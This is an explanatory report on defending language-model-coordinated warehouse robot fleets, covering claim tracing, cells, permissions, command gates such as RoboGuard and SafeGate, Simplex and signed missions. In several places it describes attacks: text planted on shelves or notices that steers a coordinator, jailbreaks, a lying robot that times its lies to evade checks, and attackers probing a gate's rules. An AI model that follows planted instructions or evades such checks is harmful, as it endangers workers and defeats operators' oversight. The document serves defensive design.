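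Xie and colleagues take a related approach with software agents. Their add-on traces each claim back through the messages that carried it and intervenes when a false one starts to spread. In at least 89% of runs, it kept the team from ending up with the false claim. This figure isn't comparable with the gate's 36.6%, because it is based on software agents' beliefs, while the gate's is based on robots' actions. The two can move in opposite directions, as they did in the outside attack on the warehouse patrol, where the gate halved violations but robots repeated the false claim slightly more often. The researchers who tested the gate think the robots were mentioning the claim but marking it as unverified.

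Tracing a claim to its source also prevents double counting. If five robots repeat what robot 117 told them about the aisle, a planner may receive six matching reports, although only robot 117 reported being there. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how such repetition turns unverified claims into shared assumptions. Software that takes the median of robots' reports should count all six as one.

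To make this possible, robots would have to send more than a sentence. Huang and colleagues recommend labelling each claim with its type, source, supporting evidence, any authorisation, scope and age. Robot 117's message would then name the driver as its source and show no inspection record. A compromised robot could still invent these details, so other software has to check the evidence.

### Saving enough checks for the end

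Physical checks use up time and battery, and an attacker can wait until the team has none to spare. In Anand and Pappas's simulated survey, four robots measured a grid of 36 squares, and one of them could lie. Each robot could take 14 measurements, about five more than its share of the grid required, and could use the spare ones to check its neighbours. But every entry on the shared map names the robot that made it, so the liar can count how many measurements its neighbours have left and lie once they have none left to check its claims.

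Their solution is a deadline for new claims, with some checks held back until after it. Suppose neighbour j reserves Rⱼ checks and picks at random from at most Eⱼ unchecked claims. The chance that at least one neighbour checks a given claim is then at least

1 − exp(−(R₁/E₁ + R₂/E₂ + …))

If three neighbours each reserve five checks and choose from up to 10 claims, the probability is at least 1 − exp(−1.5), or about 78%. Reaching 90% takes about eight checks each, more than these robots had to spare.

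Anand and Pappas didn't test the deadline, but they argue that a fixed rule is better than relying on the prompt to produce enough checks.

Counting failed checks would catch a robot that lies carelessly. A language model playing the attacker was told to cause only a few alarms, but it lied about 12 times per run and set off 10 to 12 more alarms than an honest robot would have. A scripted attacker that planned its lies did similar damage while causing at most 1.4 extra alarms of either type.

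A warehouse runs continuously, so it has no natural deadline. An operator could set one every hour, stop accepting new claims about closed aisles ten minutes before it, and have a few robots use that time to inspect a random selection of the claims already made. An aisle reported open during those ten minutes would stay closed until the next hour.

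## Dividing the fleet, the permissions and the network

An operator can limit the damage from a compromised coordinator by assigning fewer robots to each one. Suppose each of the four zones in the example warehouse has its own coordinator, which sends 50 orders a minute to 50 robots. If an attacker takes over the coordinator in zone 2 and staff stop it after five minutes, it will have sent 250 bad orders to 50 robots. A single coordinator for all four zones would have sent 1,000 bad orders to 200 robots.

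A cell is a group of robots with its own coordinator, credentials and data, designed so that a failure in one cell doesn't spread to others. Using a separate model call for each robot only keeps one robot's text out of another's input, while cells also separate the logins and stored data that the calls use.

Dividing the fleet means each failure stops fewer robots, but it doesn't make failures rarer. If each of the four coordinators is down 0.1% of the time, independently of the others, the fleet still loses about 1,750 robot-hours a year. Some part of the warehouse has no coordinator for about 35 hours a year, compared with 8.8 hours for a single coordinator, but the other 150 robots keep working for almost all of that time.

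### Cells in cloud engineering

The idea comes from cloud computing, where AWS's *Reducing the Scope of Impact with Cell-Based Architecture* (2024) compares cells to the watertight compartments of a ship. Each cell is a complete copy of a service, has a fixed maximum size and shares no databases with other cells. AWS also encourages using a separate account for each cell. If ten cells share 100 requests equally and one fails, 90 requests still succeed.

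A router in front of the cells uses a property of each request, such as the customer's number, to send it to the right cell. The warehouse management system could do this by looking up which zone a shelf is in and passing the job to that zone's coordinator.

Every cell depends on the router, which makes it a single point of failure, so AWS recommends making it as simple as possible. A lookup by shelf location is simple enough. If a fifth language model divided work among the four coordinators instead, an attacker who deceived that model could again affect all 200 robots.

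AWS asks designers whether they would rather have 5% of requests fail for every customer, or every request fail for 5% of customers. Cells produce the second outcome. This is usually better for a warehouse, because if one of four zones fails, the other three keep shipping while staff deal with it. It is worse if all the urgent medical supplies are in the failed zone, so the operator should spread critical stock across zones.

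AWS also argues that cells fail less often and recover faster, because engineers can test a small cell at full load and have to search fewer machines for a fault. This is plausible, but the document gives no supporting measurements.

### How shared parts undo the division

If four coordinators share one login, an attacker who steals it could compromise all four. Any of the following shared parts could let a failure spread to every cell.

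| Shared part | How it could affect all four cells |
|---|---|
| Login | One stolen password gives an attacker access to all four coordinators. |
| Update server | One bad update can reach every robot, whichever coordinator directs it. |
| Model account | A suspended account or an exhausted spending limit stops every coordinator. |
| Memory store | A false note from zone 2 can enter the other coordinators' prompts. |
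| Map | One wrong edit can mislead every robot that navigates by it. |

A single part shared by all the coordinators can cancel most of the benefit of dividing the fleet. If the four coordinators fail independently and each is down 0.1% of the time, all four will be down together for a tiny fraction of a second a year. If they also depend on one login service that is down 0.1% of the time, all four will be down together for about 8.8 hours a year, the same as for a single coordinator.

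Complete separation is rarely practical because the cells share a building and probably a model provider. But the operator can give each cell its own memory and its own copy of the map, and have someone review changes to the map before the cell accepts them. Each cell can also have its own model account and spending limit, although this won't help if the provider goes down.

### The robot-vacuum case

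In early 2026, Sammy Azdoufal wanted to drive his DJI Romo robot vacuum with a game controller. He used Claude Code, an AI programming tool, to work out how the vacuum's app communicated with DJI's servers, then wrote his own app. He logged in with his vacuum's token, a secret value that proves the right to access a device. DJI's servers sent back data from thousands of other people's vacuums.

DroneXL (2026) explains the mechanism. The vacuums use MQTT, a messaging system in which devices publish messages under named topics and a central server, called a broker, passes them to subscribers. DJI's broker checked that Azdoufal's token was valid but not which topics it entitled him to read, so he could subscribe to every device's topics at once. Encryption didn't help, because it protected messages only on their way to and from the broker, which treated him as an authorised recipient.

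DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement* is vaguer but consistent with this. It describes "a backend validation issue" that the company found in late January, and reports no evidence that anyone misused customers' data.

News reports gave different device totals. The Verge watched a live demonstration in which Azdoufal's laptop listed 6,700 devices in 24 countries and collected over 100,000 messages in nine minutes. Digitpatrox reposted The Verge's report as *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*. Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* and Lichtenberg's (2026) *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* round this up to nearly 7,000. Sims's *A developer accidentally gained control of more than 10,000 DJI devices* gives a larger total because it includes portable power stations that used the same servers.

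The evidence that Azdoufal could access the vacuums is stronger than the evidence that he could control them. During the demonstration, he used a serial number to find the vacuum of one of the reporter's colleagues, see that it was cleaning the living room and obtain a floor plan of the home. He could not drive that vacuum or use its camera, because DJI had already blocked those functions. He said he had tested remote control and live video earlier with a friend. Nobody has independently shown that he could have driven all 6,700.

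*From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026), published by the security company IOActive and written by a co-author of the underlying research, reports a different flaw that did allow control of a fleet. It describes an automated test of a Hookii lawnmower. Every mower in the fleet contained the same login, and the manufacturer's broker still used its default administrator password. Starting from one mower, the testing software reached the broker, found 267 connected robots and confirmed that it could command any of them.

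DJI's token identified one vacuum, but the broker didn't restrict the token to that vacuum's data. Hookii's mowers didn't have separate logins. A warehouse fleet needs both a separate identity for each robot and a check that every request stays within that identity's permissions.

DJI has since made its robot vacuums less dependent on its servers. *DJI adds new privacy setting to its robot vacuums* (Wilmot, 2026) reports that the Romo 2 can now keep working offline. A warehouse can similarly keep its broker and fleet manager on site and unreachable from the internet.

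### Keys and permissions

If every robot has its own key and someone steals robot 117, the operator can cancel that robot's key and keep the other 199 robots running. With a shared key like Unitree's, the operator would have to replace the key in every robot.

The operator then has to decide what each key allows. The usual rule is least privilege, which means giving each part only the permissions it needs for its job. In the example warehouse, the permissions might look like this:

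| Identity | Permitted | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 117 | send its own state reports, read its own orders | read or send messages for other robots |
| Zone 2 coordinator | assign tasks to its 50 robots | change firmware, speed limits or safety zones |
| Update service | deliver signed software to one approved cell at a time | assign tasks |
| Safety engineer, with a colleague's approval | change speed limits and safety zones | assign tasks |

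Software outside the language model has to enforce these limits. If the coordinator's account has permission to change speed limits and only the prompt forbids it, text planted on a shelf might still cause the model to change them. If the account lacks that permission, the request fails regardless of the text.

Each coordinator directs only its own cell, so none can send a fleet-wide order, such as clearing every aisle for a fire inspection. A separate program, using an account that no coordinator can access, could send these orders once a named member of staff had approved them. Emergency stops should not need approval, since nobody should have to wait to stop a robot.

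Short-lived credentials limit how long a stolen one stays useful, but they make the fleet more dependent on the login service. If credentials last an hour and robots renew them after 30 minutes, robots will start losing access when the service has been down for 30 minutes. If credentials last 24 hours and robots renew them after 12, every robot would stay connected through a 12-hour outage, but a thief could use a stolen copy for up to a day. Expired server leases similarly delayed the recovery from AWS's outage in October 2025.

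Login expiry gives little protection when planted text has misled a coordinator, because the coordinator's login is genuine and renews as normal. Permissions still limit which robots it can reach and what kinds of order it can give, but they don't stop it from sending all 50 of its robots into one aisle. Preventing that requires rules about the orders themselves.

### Enforcing the limits in software and on the network

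Many robots run on ROS 2, a software framework in which programs exchange messages on named topics. Its security tools, SROS 2, give each program a certificate that proves its identity and a signed file that lists the topics it may use. When two programs connect, they check each other's certificates and permissions. The operator can therefore allow robot 117 to publish its own state and read its own orders, and nothing else. If an attacker edits the permissions file, its signature no longer matches and the other programs reject the file.

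SROS 2 is off by default. Even when an operator turns it on, a program with missing security files starts without protection unless the operator also selects the strict setting, "Enforce". The rules restrict which topics a program can use but not the content of its messages, so a coordinator with permission to send tasks can send harmful ones. Anyone who obtains the key that signs the certificates and permissions can create an identity with any permissions, so each cell should have its own signing key.

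The VDA 5050 message format uses MQTT, as the DJI vacuums do. It specifies the topics and contents of messages but leaves security to the operator, who has to configure the broker's logins, encryption and rules about who can use which topics. Without those rules, any robot's login could expose the whole fleet's messages, as Azdoufal's token did.

The broker's access rules are fairly easy to write, because each robot's VDA 5050 topics include its manufacturer and serial number. The broker can allow robot 117 to use only the topics with its own serial number. A VDA 5050 order can also include a maximum speed for part of a route, so the operator has to check that the robot's safety-rated layer enforces a lower limit if the order allows too much.

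Operators can divide the network using IEC 62443, a series of security standards for industrial control systems. The series groups equipment with similar security needs into zones and calls the permitted connections between zones conduits. IEC 62443-3-2 requires operators to separate control systems from business systems, and recommends keeping safety equipment and wireless devices apart from the rest.

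These network zones don't automatically match the four areas of the warehouse, but an operator could draw them along the same lines. Firewalls would then block every connection the operator had not approved, so a hacked laptop in cell 3 could not contact a robot in cell 2. However, if the coordinator in cell 2 is compromised, a firewall that lets it contact its own fleet manager will usually let its harmful orders through as well.

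### Updating one cell at a time

Staged updates limit the damage from faulty software. AWS recommends updating one cell or a small group of cells first, watching for problems and restoring the old version if any appear. The warehouse could try an update on a test robot, then on one robot in zone 2, then on the rest of that zone, and finally on the other three zones.

The operator has to wait long enough between stages for faults to appear. Suppose an update gives each robot a 1% chance of failing on any given day. With fifty robots running, the chance of seeing at least one failure is about 40% after one day and 92% after five.

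An attacker can write an update that behaves normally until every robot has installed it, so waiting doesn't help much against an attack. The robots should also reject any update without a valid signature from the manufacturer. IOActive reports that a window-cleaning robot in the same research accepted any firmware without checking who had made it.

Security fixes create the opposite problem, because the last cell to receive one stays vulnerable longest. DJI released its first fix for the Romo on 8 February, but the update did not reach all the company's servers. About half an hour after DJI told The Verge that the problem was solved, Azdoufal showed that it was not. A second update on 10 February completed the repair. An operator should be able to speed up urgent fixes, and should check that every machine has received them before declaring the problem solved.

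Changes to the coordinator need the same care, because a new model version or a rewritten prompt can alter the orders for every robot in a cell even though no robot's software has changed. The operator can try each change in one cell and compare the results with those from the other three, if the model's provider keeps the old version available for a while.

### Official guidance

In December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. It offers voluntary advice on using AI with operational technology, meaning computer systems that monitor or control physical equipment. The advice is for critical infrastructure, such as dams and water treatment, so most warehouses fall outside its intended audience.

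The agencies conclude that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for such systems. Using a language model as coordinator is compatible with this advice if a separate safety-rated layer decides when robots must stop. But the coordinator could still have a robot leave a shelf across a fire exit, so something outside the model must also enforce the rule that exits stay clear.

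CISA and its partners also advise limiting AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop. One person could not review every order from the example coordinator, because 200 orders a minute would leave 0.3 seconds for each. Dividing the fleet into cells, with one person per cell, would raise this only to 1.2 seconds. The operator could realistically require approval for rare, far-reaching actions, such as fleet-wide orders.

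The agencies prefer systems that send data out to the AI without giving it permanent access to the control network. State reports are easy to send this way, but the coordinator's orders have to come back in. The fleet manager could collect them from a server outside the control network, so the coordinator never connects to that network directly. This would make it harder for an attacker to break into other machines through the coordinator's connection, although the orders themselves could still be harmful.

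Some of the other recommendations would cost little. The agencies advise recording the AI's actions under a separate identity from those used for people and ordinary machines, which would help investigators tell a coordinator's order from a technician's. They also tell operators to ask vendors whether a product can run on site and under what conditions its AI features can be switched off. The agencies don't provide measurements of how much any of the recommendations reduces risk.

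### What division costs

Smaller cells waste more of the fleet's capacity, because one cell can run short of robots while another has idle ones. In the example, the warehouse normally uses 80% of its robots, or 40 of the 50 in each zone. The table below assumes that jobs arrive at random, that their destinations are spread evenly across the warehouse, and that cells don't lend one another robots.

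| Number of cells | Robots in each | Bad orders in five minutes from one compromised coordinator | Share of time a cell needs more robots than it has | Jobs that cross a border |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 1,000 | 0.1% | none |
| 4 | 50 | 250 | 5% | 75% |
| 20 | 10 | 50 | 18% | 95% |

With four cells, at least one would be short of robots about a fifth of the time. The operator could move robots between cells before a busy period, but would have to give each robot new credentials and revoke the old ones. AWS advises building a way to move work between cells from the start, and handling it in a separate management system rather than letting the cells contact one another.

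If robots stay in their own cells, moving the kettle's shelf from zone 2 to zone 3 takes two robots, one to carry it to the border and another to pick it up there. Suppose an average job takes five minutes and each handover adds a minute of robot time. The 160 busy robots complete 1,920 jobs an hour, and 1,440 of them cross a border. The handovers therefore occupy the equivalent of 24 robots, more than half of the 40 the warehouse has to spare.

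The operator can reduce this by storing popular goods in every zone. If only 20% of jobs crossed a border, handovers would take up the equivalent of between six and seven robots. AWS similarly advises dividing the work of cloud services where its parts interact least.

Handovers can also carry an attack from one cell to another. If zone 2's coordinator can include a written note when it hands over a shelf, text planted in zone 2 may end up in the prompt of zone 3's coordinator. The handover message should therefore contain only fixed fields, such as the shelf's number and location, and zone 3 should confirm them by scanning the shelf.

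The extra computing costs are modest. Under the earlier assumptions about prompt length, four coordinators would use 28,000 input tokens a minute, compared with 22,000 for one. Maintenance is probably a bigger expense, since staff must look after four sets of credentials, logs and settings. Dividing the fleet can also cause faults, for example if someone updates the list of closed aisles in three cells and forgets the fourth.

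## Checking orders before a robot carries them out

A coordinator with the right permissions can still send all 50 of its robots into one aisle. To prevent this, the operator needs a command gate, a check outside the language model that accepts or rejects each order by fixed rules. In the example warehouse, each cell's gate sits between its coordinator and its fleet manager.

Putting the same rules in the coordinator's prompt is not enough. *Physical Agentic AI* (2026) compared the two approaches in simulated missions with a drone and a rover. No wrongful order reached a robot when software enforced the rules as it dispatched each order, but the system stopped none of the wrongful orders when the rules were only in the prompt. The number of cases was small, so the uncertainty range for the enforced version's 100% detection rate extends down to 68%.

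### One order, step by step

Suppose the coordinator for zone 2 writes "robot 117 takes shelf 2041 to packing station 5". The gate handles this in four steps.

1. It converts the text into fixed fields for the robot, action, shelf, destination, speed limit and time of issue. If a field is missing or names something that doesn't exist, the gate rejects the order.
2. It checks that this coordinator may give this kind of order to robot 117.
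3. It tests the order against the site's rules.
4. It accepts the order, rejects it or holds it.

The first step must not involve guessing. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026), a design for such a gate, forbids this step from replacing an unknown object with the nearest known one.

These are three sample rules for the third step:

- **Place:** reject an order that sends a robot into a closed aisle or leaves a shelf within 2 metres of a fire exit.
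- **Speed and load:** reject an order to carry more than 500 kg, to exceed 1.5 metres per second, or to exceed 1 metre per second with more than 300 kg.
- **Separation:** hold an order if eight other robots already have orders in the same aisle.

| Check | Robot 117 takes shelf 2041 to packing station 5 | Robot 118 takes shelf 2063 to floor position F12 |
|---|---|---|
| Format | complete | complete |
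| Permission | robot is in zone 2 | robot is in zone 2 |
| Place | station is open | F12 is 1 metre from a fire exit |
| Speed and load | 320 kg at 1 m/s | 280 kg at 1.5 m/s |
| Separation | five other robots in the aisle | three other robots in the aisle |
| Result | accept | reject |

The gate would hold the first order if the aisle already had eight robots, and release it when one left. Holding an order suits problems that time or more information can solve, such as a robot whose position is unknown. The gate can't ask a person about every held order. If staff had to review just 1% of the fleet's 12,000 orders an hour, they would get one every 30 seconds.

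When the gate rejects an order, it can send the coordinator the reason, so that the coordinator can propose a better order. But an attacker who controls the coordinator can use these explanations to learn the gate's rules.

An order that passes the format check may still be nonsense. *Correctness Boundaries of Typed Plans for Natural-Language Robot Fleet Control* (2026) distinguishes choosing an available action from assembling a coherent mission, and argues that they need different checks. For example, a plan that sends two robots for the same shelf can consist entirely of valid orders. *Physical Agentic AI* found that when a model lacked a value it needed, it would fill in a plausible one, which passed a check on names. Similarly, if the coordinator invents a shelf number that matches a real shelf, the gate will find the number in the database and miss the error.

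The sample place rule also checks only the robot's destination, because the fleet manager chooses the route afterwards. The operator needs a second check on the finished route, or a robot could drive through a closed aisle to reach an open station.

### RoboGuard's rules in temporal logic

The three sample rules are simple enough for a programmer to write by hand. Rules about what a robot may do over a series of steps are easier to express in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. For example,

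G ¬goto(exit_B)

means that at every step (G), the robot does not (¬) go to exit B. *Plug in the Safety Chip* (2023) used temporal logic to constrain robots that language models direct, but somebody still had to supply the constraints. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, had a second language model write them for the robot's current surroundings.

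RoboGuard starts with rules written in plain language. The experiments used three, which required the robot to respect privacy, harm nobody and avoid potentially hazardous areas. A language model uses these rules and the robot's current map to write temporal-logic formulas for the places and objects on the map. This model isn't given the user's instructions, so a jailbreak aimed at the planner doesn't reach it. Conventional software then turns the formulas into a state machine and uses it to check the proposed plan. If the plan violates any formula, the software replaces it with a plan that satisfies all of them.

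Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the result always satisfies the formulas, whatever the planner proposed, but the proof doesn't show that the formulas are the right ones. If the second model fails to write a formula for exit B, a plan to block exit B will pass.

Tests of RoboGuard covered 70 harmful requests, including blocking an emergency exit and knocking a shelf onto a bystander, in three kinds of simulated environment. With the jailbreaking program RoboPAIR, the planner produced unsafe plans in 92.3% of tests without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. An attacker who could see the guard's internal workings raised the rate with RoboGuard to 5.2%. RoboGuard did not block any of the safe tasks. On a physical wheeled robot, all 35 jailbroken requests worked without RoboGuard and none did with it.

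The 2.3% rate doesn't carry over directly to a fleet, because RoboGuard's failures came from missing or unsuitable formulas. An attacker who compromised the coordinator and found one gap could send the same kind of order every time, so more than 23 of 1,000 bad orders could get through.

In one set of environments, attacks succeeded 4.3% of the time when the second model reasoned step by step and 12.8% of the time when it wrote the formulas straight away.

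RoboGuard did much worse in a rival team's tests, reported in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026). The team gave several systems 230 commands for robots that assist people, navigate and handle objects. RoboGuard authorized 39 of the 100 unsafe commands and blocked 21 of the 83 safe ones. It also authorized 28 of 30 hazardous tasks in a household simulator. Its rules failed to catch dangers that arose from missing information, such as what a bottle contained, or from what the robot left behind after finishing.

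Obi and colleagues' own gate, SafeGate, authorized none of the 100 unsafe commands and 77 of the 83 safe ones. They wrote both the benchmark and SafeGate's library of hazards, so their comparison probably favors SafeGate. Even so, blocking 6 of every 83 safe orders would be a serious problem in the warehouse, where it would stop about 870 an hour.

### Simplex: handing over to a controller you trust

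Simplex instead lets an untrusted controller run until a trusted one has to take over. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed it for testing complex new controllers on safety-critical systems. It has three parts: an unverified high-performance controller, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that decides which one is in charge.

The monitor has to switch while the safe controller can still prevent an accident. Suppose a robot is driving towards a shelf at 1.5 metres per second, and its safe controller only brakes. If it takes 0.2 seconds to react and brakes at 1 metre per second squared, the distance it needs is

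speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × braking) = 1.5 × 0.2 + 1.5² ÷ 2 = 1.425 metres

If the monitor checks ten times a second, the robot can travel another 0.15 metres between checks. The monitor therefore has to switch away from the untrusted controller when the robot is about 1.6 metres from the shelf. At 2 metres, the untrusted controller can stay in control.

The safe controller's region of attraction is the set of situations from which it can recover. Simplex guarantees safety if engineers have calculated this region correctly, the safe controller works, and the monitor has accurate measurements and switches in time. The guarantee does not depend on how the untrusted controller behaves, so that controller could be a language model or an attacker.

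A cautious estimate of the safe region makes the monitor take over more often than it needs to. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) address this by giving a mobile robot several safe controllers and calculating the safe region for its current context. Their system stayed safe when they introduced faults, and it protected a robot whose main controller was trained by imitation.

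A warehouse could copy this arrangement, with the coordinator as the untrusted part and a simple rule, such as sending the nearest free robot, as the trusted one. The guarantee wouldn't automatically carry over, though. Distance shows whether one robot can still brake before hitting a shelf, but no comparable measurement shows whether 200 robots can still get out of a traffic jam. *ADMITBench* (2026), a benchmark for language models that advise industrial plants, also separates the model's proposal from an independent decision, and it explicitly disclaims the formal guarantees of a verified Simplex system.

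### Control barrier functions

Instead of switching controllers, the robot's software can adjust each movement just enough to keep it safe. A control barrier function does this by turning safety into a number, h, that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the limit. The situations in which h is at least zero form the safe set. The robot stays in this set if its movements always satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh

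Here dh/dt is how fast h is changing, and α is a positive number that the designer chooses. The condition allows h to fall quickly when it is large, but not to fall at all once it reaches zero.

Suppose a robot must stay at least 1 metre from a shelf. If d is its distance from the shelf, then h = d − 1. When the robot drives straight at the shelf with speed v, h falls at the same speed, so the condition becomes

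v ≤ α(d − 1)

With α = 0.5 per second, the robot may drive at up to 1.5 metres per second when it is 4 metres away and up to 0.5 when it is 2 metres away, and it must have stopped by 1 metre.

The guarantee holds only if the robot can make the movements the condition requires. With α = 0.5, the robot never needs to brake harder than 0.75 metres per second squared, which is within its limit of 1. With α = 2, it could still be travelling at full speed 1.75 metres from the shelf. Even with no reaction delay, it would stop about 0.6 metres from the shelf, much closer than the safe distance.

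The software also needs accurate distance measurements, and it has to update its calculation often and account for anything else that moves. If a person walks towards the robot, h can fall even after the robot has stopped.

Ravichandran and colleagues note that established methods of this sort often need precise rules and a known environment. Jäger and colleagues add that filters that recalculate movements can make a robot chatter, meaning that it switches rapidly between commands. Such a filter should run in the onboard controller, since the coordinator sends each robot only one order a minute.

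### The safety-rated layer

A command gate and an onboard controller are ordinary software, which can crash or be hacked. People near the robots therefore need protection that still works when both fail. On a warehouse robot, this is usually a laser scanner that detects people and a certified circuit that applies the brakes.

The main standard for these machines is ISO 3691-4, which covers autonomous mobile robots among other vehicles (ISO, 2023). According to a summary by ANSI, the American standards body, a vehicle's brakes must work when the power fails and engage automatically if it loses control of its speed or steering. They must also be able to stop the vehicle within the range at which it detects people.

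At 1.5 metres per second, the example robot needs about 1.4 metres to stop, so a scanner that detects people at 1.6 metres leaves a small margin. At 2 metres per second, it needs 2.4 metres. If a heavy load or a wet floor halves its deceleration, it needs 2.55 metres even at 1.5 metres per second. Both distances are longer than 1.6 metres, so the robot could hit someone even if the scanner and brakes worked correctly.

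The safety-rated layer must not take its settings from the coordinator, because planted text could then raise the speed limit or shorten the scanner's range. The layer should measure speed with its own sensors and enforce its own limit.

### What the standards and the law require

Robot arms come under ISO 10218, a different standard from the one for driverless trucks. Its 2025 edition covers industrial robots and the installations that use them. An operator with arms mounted on vehicles may need to consult both standards.

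In Europe, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces an older directive. According to Pilz's *Guide to the Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2023), it becomes mandatory on 20 January 2027. Several of its requirements bear directly on a fleet with a language-model coordinator:

- Connecting another device, including a remote one, must not lead to a hazardous situation.
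- Manufacturers must protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or intentional corruption, and the machine must keep evidence of any intervention in its software.
- Control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard.
- Autonomous mobile machines must perform their safety functions themselves, even when a remote supervisor orders their actions.

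A draft European standard, prEN 50742, explains how to meet the rules on protecting machinery against corruption. IBF Solutions, a machine-safety company, says the standard is meant to protect a machine's control functions, especially its safety functions, from unauthorized interference, rather than to provide general IT security.

The regulation also requires control systems with "self-evolving behaviour" to keep a machine within its defined task and movement space. This seems to require a command gate, but the regulation's definitions don't include "self-evolving behaviour", and it is unclear whether the term covers a coordinator whose model stays the same between updates.

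If a vendor sells a command gate separately as protection for people, the gate may have to meet the regulation's requirements for safety components, because the regulation lists "software ensuring safety functions" as a possible safety component. It is simpler to leave the protection of people to the safety-rated layer and use the gate for everything else.

The requirements under the EU's AI Act are less settled. Social Europe's opinion article *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* says that a 2026 amendment removed machinery from the Act's directly applicable high-risk rules, and that the European Commission has until August 2028 to write equivalents into the Machinery Regulation. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) describes the same change as a postponement to August 2028. On either account, manufacturers can't yet rely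 on the AI Act to specify how to test an AI safety function in a machine.

### Safe orders that are still wrong

Nothing in the safety-rated layer prevents a robot from delivering goods to a thief. Suppose planted text leads the coordinator to send shelf 2041 to the loading dock instead of packing station 5. The dock is open, the load is permitted and the aisle is clear, so the order also passes all three sample rules.

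Chepuri and Srivastava call this safety-compliant mission hijacking. In their example, a hospital robot is taking medicine to Station 101 when it reads a notice saying that the station is closed and all packages should go to Station 103. The new route is safe, but nobody with authority has approved it.

In their solution, an authorized person or system signs each mission in advance. The signed mission specifies the robot, the object, the permitted places and actions, and an expiry time. The gate checks every action against the mission, and text from a camera can never change the destination. If Station 101 really is closed, someone has to sign a new mission.

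The researchers tested this with two language models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen2.5 7B. In 240 attack trials, the models followed the false instructions 109 times, and the gate rejected all 109 resulting actions. The gate is built to reject any action outside the signed mission, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. They call the results preliminary and have not yet tested the system with a simulator or a robot.

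In the warehouse, the management system could sign each transport job with its shelf and destination. The coordinator would still choose which of the cell's 50 robots to send, but could not change where the shelf went. An order to take shelf 2041 to the dock would fail because no signed job matched it. But a thief who could create jobs in the management system would get a valid signature, and the gate would let the shelf through.

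Blockages are harder to prevent, because a coordinator can cause one by doing nothing. If it never sends robots to charge, the gate has no bad order to reject. The operator needs a separate alarm for overdue work, such as a job that has waited longer than ten minutes.

### Permitted orders that do harm together

A gate that checks orders one at a time can approve a set of orders that is harmful as a whole. Suppose an aisle has five robots and a limit of eight, and the coordinator sends a batch of 50 orders, each moving another robot into the aisle. If the gate compares each order with the current count of five, all 50 pass. The gate should instead process the orders in sequence and add each accepted order to the count, which would limit it to accepting three.

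Dividing the fleet into cells makes it harder to limit the number of robots in an aisle. If two cells share a border aisle with a limit of eight robots, and each gate counts only its own cell's robots, 16 could end up there. Either one cell has to control the aisle, or the two gates need a shared count.

Orders that are each safe alone can also cause harm together. For example, a rule might require 1.5 metres of clear space in a corridor 3 metres wide, where a parked shelf takes up 1 metre. One shelf on either side leaves 2 metres, but shelves on both sides leave only 1 metre. The gate can catch this if it tests the floor as it will be after each order, including everything that earlier orders will have moved.

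Software can compare every pair of 200 orders, or 19,900 pairs, almost instantly, but somebody must first have realized that a particular combination is dangerous. Obi and colleagues included tasks whose elements were hazardous only in combination, and RoboGuard authorized most of them.

### When the gate shares the coordinator's weaknesses

False reports will lead the gate to approve wrong orders, just as they will lead the coordinator to issue them. The gate should therefore use only reports that have passed the earlier checks on sensors and positions, and hold any order that depends on an unconfirmed report.

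A gate that uses a language model may make the same mistakes as the coordinator. In Ravichandran and colleagues' experiments, the planner and RoboGuard's rule-writing model were both GPT-4o. The rule-writing model didn't see the user's instructions, which protected it from jailbreaks in them, but it still read a map of the robot's surroundings. If software put the words on a sign into that map, planted text could reach both models. The reported attacks went through the planner's prompts, so they don't show how well RoboGuard would resist text planted in the map. The researchers acknowledge that a severely compromised map would cause safety failures.

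SafeGate has a similar weakness. A language model lists the possible hazards, then fixed code decides whether to authorize the command. If the model reports no hazards and no missing information, the code authorizes the command by default. The code always makes the same decision for the same model output, but it can't account for hazards that the model omits.

A language model is safer when it can only make the gate stricter. It could read each batch of orders and flag anything odd for the gate to hold, but not approve an order that the fixed rules reject. An attacker who deceived it could delay good orders or hide a warning, but could not send a robot to a fire exit that the rules protect.

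## Backup coordinators and why copies fail together

A command gate can reject a bad order, but it can't issue a replacement, and it has nothing to check when the coordinator stops sending orders. To keep the fleet working, the operator needs a second source of orders.

A standby coordinator takes over if the active one stops. Another option is to run several replicas at once and have a simple program, the voter, pass on whichever order the majority chose. A standby doesn't protect against wrong orders, because a coordinator that sends harmful orders on time looks healthy to the software that decides when to switch. Replicas can outvote a wrong order unless most of them make the same mistake.

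### Handing over to a standby

Failover is the switch from a failed coordinator to its standby. In the example warehouse, the active coordinator could send a "still working" signal every few seconds, and a monitoring program could activate the standby after several missed signals. The standby needs a record of the jobs under way, or it will assign them again. The fleet manager should keep that record, since the failed coordinator's memory may be unreachable.

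If two coordinators were each down 0.1% of the time and failed independently, both would be down at once for about 32 seconds a year. If a tenth of each one's downtime had a cause that also stopped the other, such as an outage at a shared provider, this would rise to about 53 minutes.

A standby that runs the same software on the same data may fail for the same reason as the original. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) describes how this happened in UK air traffic control on 28 August 2023. The flight planning software received a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris that included a waypoint coded DVL, for Devil's Lake in North Dakota. While searching for the point where the aircraft would leave UK airspace, the software mistook this waypoint for Deauville in France, which has the same code.

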